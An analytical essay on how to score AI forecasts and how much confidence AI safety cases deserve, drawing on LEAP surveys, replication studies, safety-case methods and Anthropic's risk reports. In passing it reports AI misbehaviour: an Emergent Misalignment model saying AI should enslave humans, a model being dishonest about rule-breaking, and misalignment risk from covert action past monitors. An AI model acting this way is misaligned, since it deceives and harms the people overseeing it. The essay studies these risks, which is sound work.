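| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026, before the survey had closed |

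The FrontierMath result comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of the Institute's report noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the scores.

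Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts, including his own, with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his comparison is less reliable than scoring every LEAP question would be.

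He also explains his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark to be followed by one from 10% to 12%, when the equivalent on the relevant scale is 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then improved. An explanation like this is often more useful to a reader than the score, because it shows whether the error is likely to recur.

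The LEAP panel's average forecasts of AI's impact have risen only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-point scale of technologies. It reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

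In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The often-quoted 20% is the median of probabilities that varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 50%.

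Some sceptics on the panel thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that language models lacked. Others had no such doubts but pointed to the Clay Institute's rules. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day in the statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI has therefore done what LEAP asked about, a year before the earliest of LEAP's three dates.

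The forecasts may still be scored as if it hadn't. Under LEAP's rule, the answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and, if AI assisted a human, a majority of five expert mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The Clay Institute responded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that computer verification alone isn't enough for the prize, and mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

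The prize rules also require two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, found this rule while preparing his forecast and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. If LEAP's organisers wait for the prize, the answer for 2027 will be no, and Mayland will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Todd, who gave 7% for the same date and now calls it "woefully off", would also get an excellent score, 0.005. But LEAP's rule mentions only a credible report of a solution, not the prize, so the organisers could defend an earlier yes, which would give both men scores worse than 0.85.

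Other forecasters answered questions that sound alike but differ. In late 2025, the Metaculus forecast for isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, was 38%. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also on Metaculus, required the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, so the proof probably wouldn't count for the second question.

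Suppose LEAP eventually records a yes for 2030. The median expert, who gave it a 20% chance, would get a Brier score of 0.64, but one in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% should happen. Suppose also that the panel is either calibrated or so pessimistic that 60% of the events it puts at 20% happen. A yes is then three times as likely if the panel is pessimistic. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be 75% sure that the panel is pessimistic, and a reader who gave pessimism only a 10% chance should move to 25%. The panel's size doesn't strengthen this evidence, because all 277 experts in that survey were forecasting the same event.

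The long run of benchmark results is better evidence that the panel underestimated AI's abilities, although those results share a cause with one another and with the proof. None of them tests the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. In 2026 the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The mathematics results make rapid progress more likely, but they don't show whether 10% is the right figure for that case.

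### Forecasts of research results

Predicting whether an alignment approach will work is more like predicting the result of an experiment than the result of a benchmark. Before releasing *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) checked how predictable experimental results like theirs are. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then also answered unrelated questions maliciously, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time.

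Before publishing its results, one team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Mixing in alternatives helped because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability and can't be scored. Surprising results are also more likely to become famous papers, so a test based on famous papers will make researchers look worse at prediction than they are. It would be fairer to ask researchers for a probability for every item, run all the experiments, and score all the answers.

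In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people pairs of research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five experts judged pairs from research on language processing and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained for the task and given a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time on the same pairs. The experts' result is a reason to be wary of trusting a researcher's sense of which method sounds better, though experts may still be able to judge ideas in their own specialism.

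Other sciences have more data. Several projects have repeated published experiments and asked researchers beforehand, often through betting markets, which findings would hold up.

| Findings repeated | Average forecast | Share that held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 in psychology (Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 55% | 39% |
| 18 in economics (Camerer and colleagues, 2016) | 75% | 61% |
| 21 in social science, from *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 63% | 62% |
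| 5 in cancer biology (Benjamin and colleagues, 2017) | 75% | 0% |

Forecasters gave estimates that were too high in three of the four projects, but they were better at telling strong findings from weak ones. The markets were on the right side of 50% for 71% of the psychology findings and 86% of those from *Nature* and *Science*. In the cancer project, scientists with more highly cited work were more accurate, but those with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. Five experiments are too few to establish much, but the result for topic expertise fits the worry that the people closest to an alignment approach may be poor judges of it.

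Predictions about clinical trials are a closer parallel, because the forecasters were running the trials. Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues (2022) asked 740 lead investigators how likely their own trial was to succeed on its main measure, to recruit enough patients, and to finish on time. The investigators were too optimistic about all three. Their average Brier score for the main result was 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. It was 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for finishing on time, both much worse than always saying 50%. They did have some ability to tell which trials would succeed, since a successful trial had a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one about three times in four.

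If a research team's predictions rank experiments well by their chance of success but run 15 percentage points too high, a reader can still use them by subtracting 15 points. Nobody can make that correction for alignment researchers until someone has collected their predictions.

### Scoring people before the outcome arrives

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. Researchers have three partial substitutes for waiting for those outcomes.

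The easiest check is for researchers to predict the results of their own experiments. Before each run, a researcher writes down the possible results and a probability for each, and sends the list to a colleague outside the project. Someone who runs five experiments a month has 60 scored predictions after a year. The colleague has to count abandoned experiments too, or the record will include only those that went well. The researcher can also affect the outcome by choosing easy experiments or adjusting the method until it works, so it helps to have other people predict the same results. If they do as well as the researcher, the researcher's knowledge of the approach isn't adding much.

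A second substitute is to choose short-term questions that bear on the long-term claim. The cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were such questions, though participants expected even one of the best to narrow their disagreement only slightly. LEAP's question about smaller disasters is another candidate. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if so, a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of such an event by 2035 at 31%. But panellists most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and such an event could provide no evidence about whether an alignment approach works.

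For a specific approach, a series of forecasts about successive models would be more useful. For example, researchers could predict what share of planted sabotage the judges of AI debates will catch with each new model. Someone who expects debate to fail against superintelligence should usually expect this share to fall as models improve, and can predict how fast. After four or five generations, researchers could see who had predicted the trend better, but not whether it will continue beyond the models tested.

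The third substitute, reciprocal scoring, doesn't need an outcome. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and score each person on how close their answer is to another group's median. If everyone believes the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, each person's best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

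In the first of the two experiments, on questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups did better than people whose pay didn't depend on accuracy. In the second, superforecasters estimated how many Covid deaths different policies would prevent. The method produced usable estimates, but nobody could check them because only one set of policies was tried.

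The obvious risk is that it rewards conformity. Take the tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad, and suppose the other group's median was the superforecasters' 2.3%. Here is how two forecasters would have scored, with lower scores better:

| Forecast for a gold-level result | Score against the other group | Score against the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.16 |

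Reciprocal scoring would have given a low score to the forecaster who correctly predicted the result. Karger and Monrad's first experiment doesn't rule this out, because it covered questions on which a typical skilled forecaster has a reasonable idea of the answer. The method is weakest when a few people know something that the other group doesn't, or when both groups share a mistake. AI safety researchers often know what their colleagues think, so they could get good scores by repeating the common view.

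Organisers can limit the damage by asking each person for their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median. They would use only the prediction for the reciprocal score, but publish both numbers. This removes the reward for misreporting one's own view, but also the incentive to think hard about it. Organisers can also compare the two numbers to find agreement that panel members don't know about. For example, most members might privately put an approach's chance of failure at 40% but expect everyone else to say 10%.

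## Confidence in a whole safety argument

Scoring a researcher's predictions shows how far to trust their individual claims. A developer deciding whether to release a model relies on dozens of claims, and also has to judge whether together they show that the model is safe enough. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Operators of British oil rigs and railways have written safety cases for decades, and some AI developers now publish similar documents about their models.

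The conclusion of a safety argument is usually a plain statement, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The confidence it deserves depends on the confidence in each part of the argument and on how the parts fit together.

### Seven parts that must all hold

Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. It claims that if someone uses the model for a new kind of attack, the developer will take the model offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and switch the model off within one more. The overall claim therefore depends on seven things. Each of the three smaller claims needs good evidence and a side condition, such as that the evidence comes from a trustworthy source, and the three claims together must be enough to support the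 overall claim.

If the parts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven confidences. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a part is 1 minus the confidence in it:

overall confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

With the same confidence in every part, the two methods give these results:

| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
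| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 48% | at least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | at least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | at least 95.1% |

A developer who wants 95% confidence in this fragment needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult. To show at the usual 95% level that their "99.3%" can be trusted, a person would have to get more than 420 unrelated claims right in a row. The fragment is also only a small piece of the full case. If 50 parts must all hold, each would need about 99.9% for 95% confidence overall.

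Multiplying assumes that the parts fail independently. Adding doubts works without that assumption, because the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' individual chances of failing. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the methods in earlier work, point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that adding doubts also works for correlated claims. In the cyberattack example, the same team and budget may be behind all three claims, so the claims will tend to be true or false together. This raises the overall confidence, but never above that of the weakest part. Seven parts at 99.3% each therefore give an overall confidence between 95.1% and 99.3%.

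Both methods can assign lower confidence to a more thorough argument. If a developer replaces the single claim "our monitoring works" with ten carefully checked claims, each slightly uncertain, the calculated confidence may well fall even though the reader has learned more. Bloomfield and Rushby now say that these calculations always give very low confidence in the final claim and are largely unaffected by how the argument is built. They no longer recommend either method for general use, though they keep them for some special cases.

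The arithmetic can still help a team decide what to work on. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, undermines part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues consider two for the fragment. One is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures. With their illustrative numbers, overall confidence starts at 17%. Answering the doubt about detection would raise it to 25%, and answering the doubt about managers, to 20%. Nobody should believe these percentages, but comparing them gives some reason to look at detection first.

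### Several reasons to believe the same thing

The calculation changes if the parts are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that never runs unless a fault activates it. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If each method misses problems independently of the other, it is the doubts that multiply:

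5% × 10% = 0.5%

The combined confidence is 99.5%. If the argument had needed two separate claims to be true, the same two numbers would have given 85.5%. A reader who sees only "95%" and "90%" beside two boxes in a diagram can't tell which calculation applies.

The 99.5% depends on the two methods being different enough. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a side condition, and show that if we are only 90% sure of it, the overall confidence falls to just under 90%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes sense only if the testing is worthless whenever the condition fails. If failure just means that both methods miss the same problems, we still have the 95% from testing, and the overall confidence is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

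For AI systems, a flaw shared by several kinds of evidence is a bigger worry. Suppose a developer has results from tests before release, monitoring during training and a pilot inside the company. Each leaves a 5% doubt about whether the model has harmful aims. But all three rely on the assumption that the model couldn't hide such aims. There is a 2% chance that this assumption is wrong, which would make all three worthless. If the assumption holds, each leaves a doubt of about 3.1%, and these doubts are independent.

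| Kinds of evidence | Remaining doubt if all flaws are independent | Remaining doubt with the 2% shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Three | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The second kind of evidence is useful, but the third and any after it add practically nothing. The developer would do better to test the shared assumption, because halving the doubt about it would roughly halve the total doubt.

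Often nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the combined confidence under different assumptions about the overlap. Two kinds of evidence that each give 49% confidence would together give 74% if they were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% (if one covers only what the other covers) to 98% (if they cover entirely different problems). A cautious assessor who can't show that the two are independent should claim no more confidence than the stronger one supports alone.

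### NASA's study of confidence calculations

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in an argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them for NASA and found no strong evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Most proposers had only shown an example in which their method gave a plausible answer.

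Two teams had gone further in evaluating their methods. One compared its method's answers with those of 31 master's students, and found that they differed by about as much as the students' own answers did when they repeated a task. But the team had used the same data to set up the method and to test it. The other team presented its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom then agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that people answering such surveys sometimes try to please the researchers, and that the experts had no data on accuracy on which to base their answers.

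Graydon and Holloway then changed the inputs in the proposers' own examples to see whether the results stayed sensible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three had no worked example that suited the exercise.

In one of these examples, a system is supposed to be safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. That works only if the list of hazards is complete. The proposers were 85% confident that it was, and their method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

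| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the developers had missed a hazard would still be told to have 86% confidence in the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and reject the argument if its list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. For arguments that pass, their new method multiplies confidence in the hazard claims by confidence in the list. In this example, confidence in the hazard claims is 90%, so the method gives much more sensible results of 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85% and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

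However, this moves much of the judgment into the first check, where someone has to decide whether 85% is enough for the list to count as complete. The reply also doesn't provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway had asked for. They wanted to know whether different analysts would get similar numbers from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about the same system would get similar numbers, and whether systems with higher numbers have fewer accidents. There have been too few of the worst kind of AI accidents to check the third, but a developer could easily give one safety case to two separate teams and compare their figures.

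Another criticism in the study is that the number can depend on how the author divides up the argument. Suppose a method averages the confidence in two hazard claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, still at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence behind it. Their method also weights each hazard by its share of the risk, so the result stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller claims share the weight of the original one.

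Graydon and Holloway also complain that few proposers explain what to do with the resulting confidence figure. A figure of 80% could be far too low, just enough, or more than enough to put a system into service. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics set out how much rigour each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers have to decide this for themselves.

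Words would not necessarily have been safer than numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about rubber seals in cold weather. But they also mention the Bay of Pigs, where the trouble came from a phrase rather than a number.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

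A developer can include a probability in a safety claim, such as "the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.1%". Barrett and colleagues note that a more modest claim like this may deserve more confidence than a claim that there is no risk. The reader then has two probabilities to consider, the 0.1% and the chance that the argument for it is sound.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine them. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

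P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument supplies only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that is 0.1%, that the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 5% if it isn't. The total is

0.1% × 0.95 + 5% × 0.05 = 0.095% + 0.25% = 0.345%

This is about three and a half times the stated risk, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer can try to reduce it in several ways:

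| Change | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.35% |
| Ten times less risk if the argument is sound (0.01%) | 0.26% |
| No risk at all if the argument is sound | 0.25% |
| Argument 99% likely to be sound | 0.15% |
| A second, independent argument for the same 0.1%, also 95% likely to be sound | 0.11% |

Even a perfect result inside the argument can't bring the total below 0.25%. Checking the argument, or adding a different one, lowers the total far more. The last row assumes that the two arguments don't share a flaw, which is as hard to establish as it was for the three kinds of evidence.

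The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about an argument could lower a stated risk of 50% as easily as raise it, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher.

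To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues look at three kinds of mistake: an inadequate *theory*, a *model* built on it that leaves out something important, and wrong *calculations*. As evidence of calculation errors, they report that hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and that a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, though mostly in rounding and copying. Retractions suggest that at least 0.1% to 1% of scientific papers would turn out to have serious flaws if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

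An argument about an AI system can be divided the same way. The theory might be that harmful aims show up in the system's behaviour, the model might be that the company's tests resemble real use, and the calculation might be the count of bad transcripts. If a reviewer is 98% confident in the theory, 98% in the model and 99% in the calculation, the argument is 95% likely to be sound. Few reviewers would be that confident in the theory or the model.

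The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is unsound. It could easily be small, because a bad argument for a model's safety doesn't make the model dangerous. A reviewer who thinks today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe might put it at 0.2%, which makes the total risk 0.105%. For a much more capable model, the same reviewer might put it at 20%, which would raise the total to about 1.1% even if the argument and the chance that it is sound stayed the same. So a developer who reuses last year's argument for a more capable model can't expect the same level of safety.

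### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its own models, so readers can follow one developer's wording over time. The reports cover several kinds of risk, including misalignment. Here, that means the risk that a model working inside an organisation takes harmful actions nobody asked for, making a later disaster more likely.

| Report | Rating of this risk |
| --- | --- |
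| Pilot, 2025 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026, on the model Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the last change because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

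Anthropic gives no number or range for these terms where a reader would expect one, neither in the executive summary of its February *Risk Report* (2026) nor in the overview, account of the method or final assessment of its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). On the official scales for intelligence and climate reports, "very unlikely" can mean a 10% chance, which is presumably higher than Anthropic means for a catastrophe. The company does give specific figures for things it can count. For example, it found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about breaking rules, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs.

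The February summary even uses "low" in two ways. A table gives separate ratings for four risks:

- Sabotage by AI models: very low but not negligible
- Automated research and development: very low
- Known types of chemical and biological weapons: very low but not negligible
- New types of chemical and biological weapons: low, but with substantial uncertainty

Just below the table, Anthropic writes that the risks are "low" for all four. In that sentence "low" must include "very low", but in the table it is a separate, higher level, since the August change would not make sense otherwise. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether "very low but not negligible" means a bigger risk than "very low", or the same risk with a reminder not to ignore it. The last rating in the list mixes the size of the risk with the strength of the evidence for it.

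It is also unclear which event the probability refers to. The April report focuses on actions that would greatly increase the chance of a later disaster, for example by half. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 10%, and there is a 1% chance that the model does something that raises it to 15%. That possibility adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of disaster. "Very low" could refer to either this figure or the 1%, which is 20 times larger.

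### How the April argument fits together

To estimate the overall risk, Anthropic separately assessed whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. If the chances were 2% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%. But both judgments rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests understated its ability and made both estimates five times too low, the true figures would be 10% and 25%, and the risk would be 2.5%, 25 times as high.

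The report then goes through six routes to harm. For each, it lists the factors that make harm less likely and rates every one "weak" or "moderate". "Very low" could still be right, because several modest safeguards can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if a moderate factor cuts the risk to a fifth and a weak one to a half, two of each cut it to a hundredth. But readers have to guess these numbers and how much the factors overlap.

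As in Graydon and Holloway's counterexample, it matters whether the list of routes is complete. Anthropic doesn't claim that it is, but argues that these six routes, and others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. That wording is honest, but if the overall risk is very low, even a small share outside the list could matter.

One of the report's intermediate conclusions is that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, and Anthropic states it "with moderate confidence". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, quoted the conclusion without those three words in a commentary. That level of confidence leaves a substantial chance that the conclusion is wrong. If moderate confidence means 80%, for example, there is a 20% chance that the model has such tendencies, and the overall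 risk is 0.1% only if a model with them would cause serious harm one time in 200.

That could be reasonable. Redwood Research argues that assessments like this one aren't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this is a claim that the risk is small even if the argument is unsound. Much of the reassurance then comes from what people already believed about the model's abilities, and it will weaken as models improve.

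*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic formalised this part of its reasoning in the August report. A formal model makes an argument easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will revise its conclusion in response to criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic essentially concedes some of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A developer that accepts an objection should either lower its confidence or explain why the objection makes no difference.

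### A sentence about the future

The April report, as first published on 7 April, also contained a prediction. Anthropic said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so".

A critic on an online forum didn't believe this and doubted that many Anthropic employees did. He stated his view precisely enough for others to dispute, saying that the company has no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk it imposes below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance. He thought the company would probably not cause a catastrophe, but he objected to calling the risk low.

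A reply on Anthropic's behalf explained that the sentence was only about the specific problems found in Mythos Preview. On 10 April, the company changed the sentence to say that, for at least those problems, there is "an achievable path to significant improvement". The changelog describes this as a clarification, but the edit limited the claim to the kinds of failure already identified and replaced the promise of low risk with one of improvement. A developer could greatly improve its safeguards and still end up with more risk than before if its models improved faster.

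The company had drafted and reviewed the original sentence without catching its ambiguity, much as Kent's colleagues had all agreed to the phrase "a serious possibility". An outsider exposed the ambiguity by giving a number, and fixing the sentence took three days.

### A different kind of statement from OpenAI

OpenAI has tended to say which side of a threshold a model is on, instead of rating the risk that remains. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. A model met the threshold for "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

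This separates the decision from the confidence behind it. Readers learn the threshold, that OpenAI is unsure whether the agent has reached it, and how the company responded. They don't learn how likely OpenAI thinks it is that the agent could help a novice, or how likely serious harm is with the safeguards in place. Anthropic does try to answer the last question, which matters most to a regulator, but in words the regulator can't convert into a number.

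### Two questions for a reviewer

Anthropic has asked outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to check its reports. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR saw the passages that the company removed from the public version and commented on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic made some further edits in response to its reviewers.

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development "very low". METR reviewed that section in May 2026 and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument and with how Anthropic interpreted some of its results.

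These two judgments are compatible because a reviewer may believe that a model is safe for reasons that aren't in the report, such as having tested it or similar models. Readers would probably have assumed that the evidence was good if METR had published only its agreement, and they might have concluded that the model was dangerous if it had published only its criticism.

Reviewers should give separate estimates of how likely the harm is, given everything they know, and how low a risk the developer's report supports on its own. They might say, "We put the risk at about 0.1%, but the evidence in this report only shows that it is below 3%." A government deciding what to do about the current model would mainly use the 0.1%. The 3% would help it judge how far it could rely on the same kind of argument for the next model, when the reviewers' other reasons for confidence may no longer apply.

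The second answer is especially valuable when a company has removed part of its evidence from the public version. Other readers can still form their own opinion of how dangerous the model is, but only someone who has seen the removed evidence can say whether it supports the conclusion.
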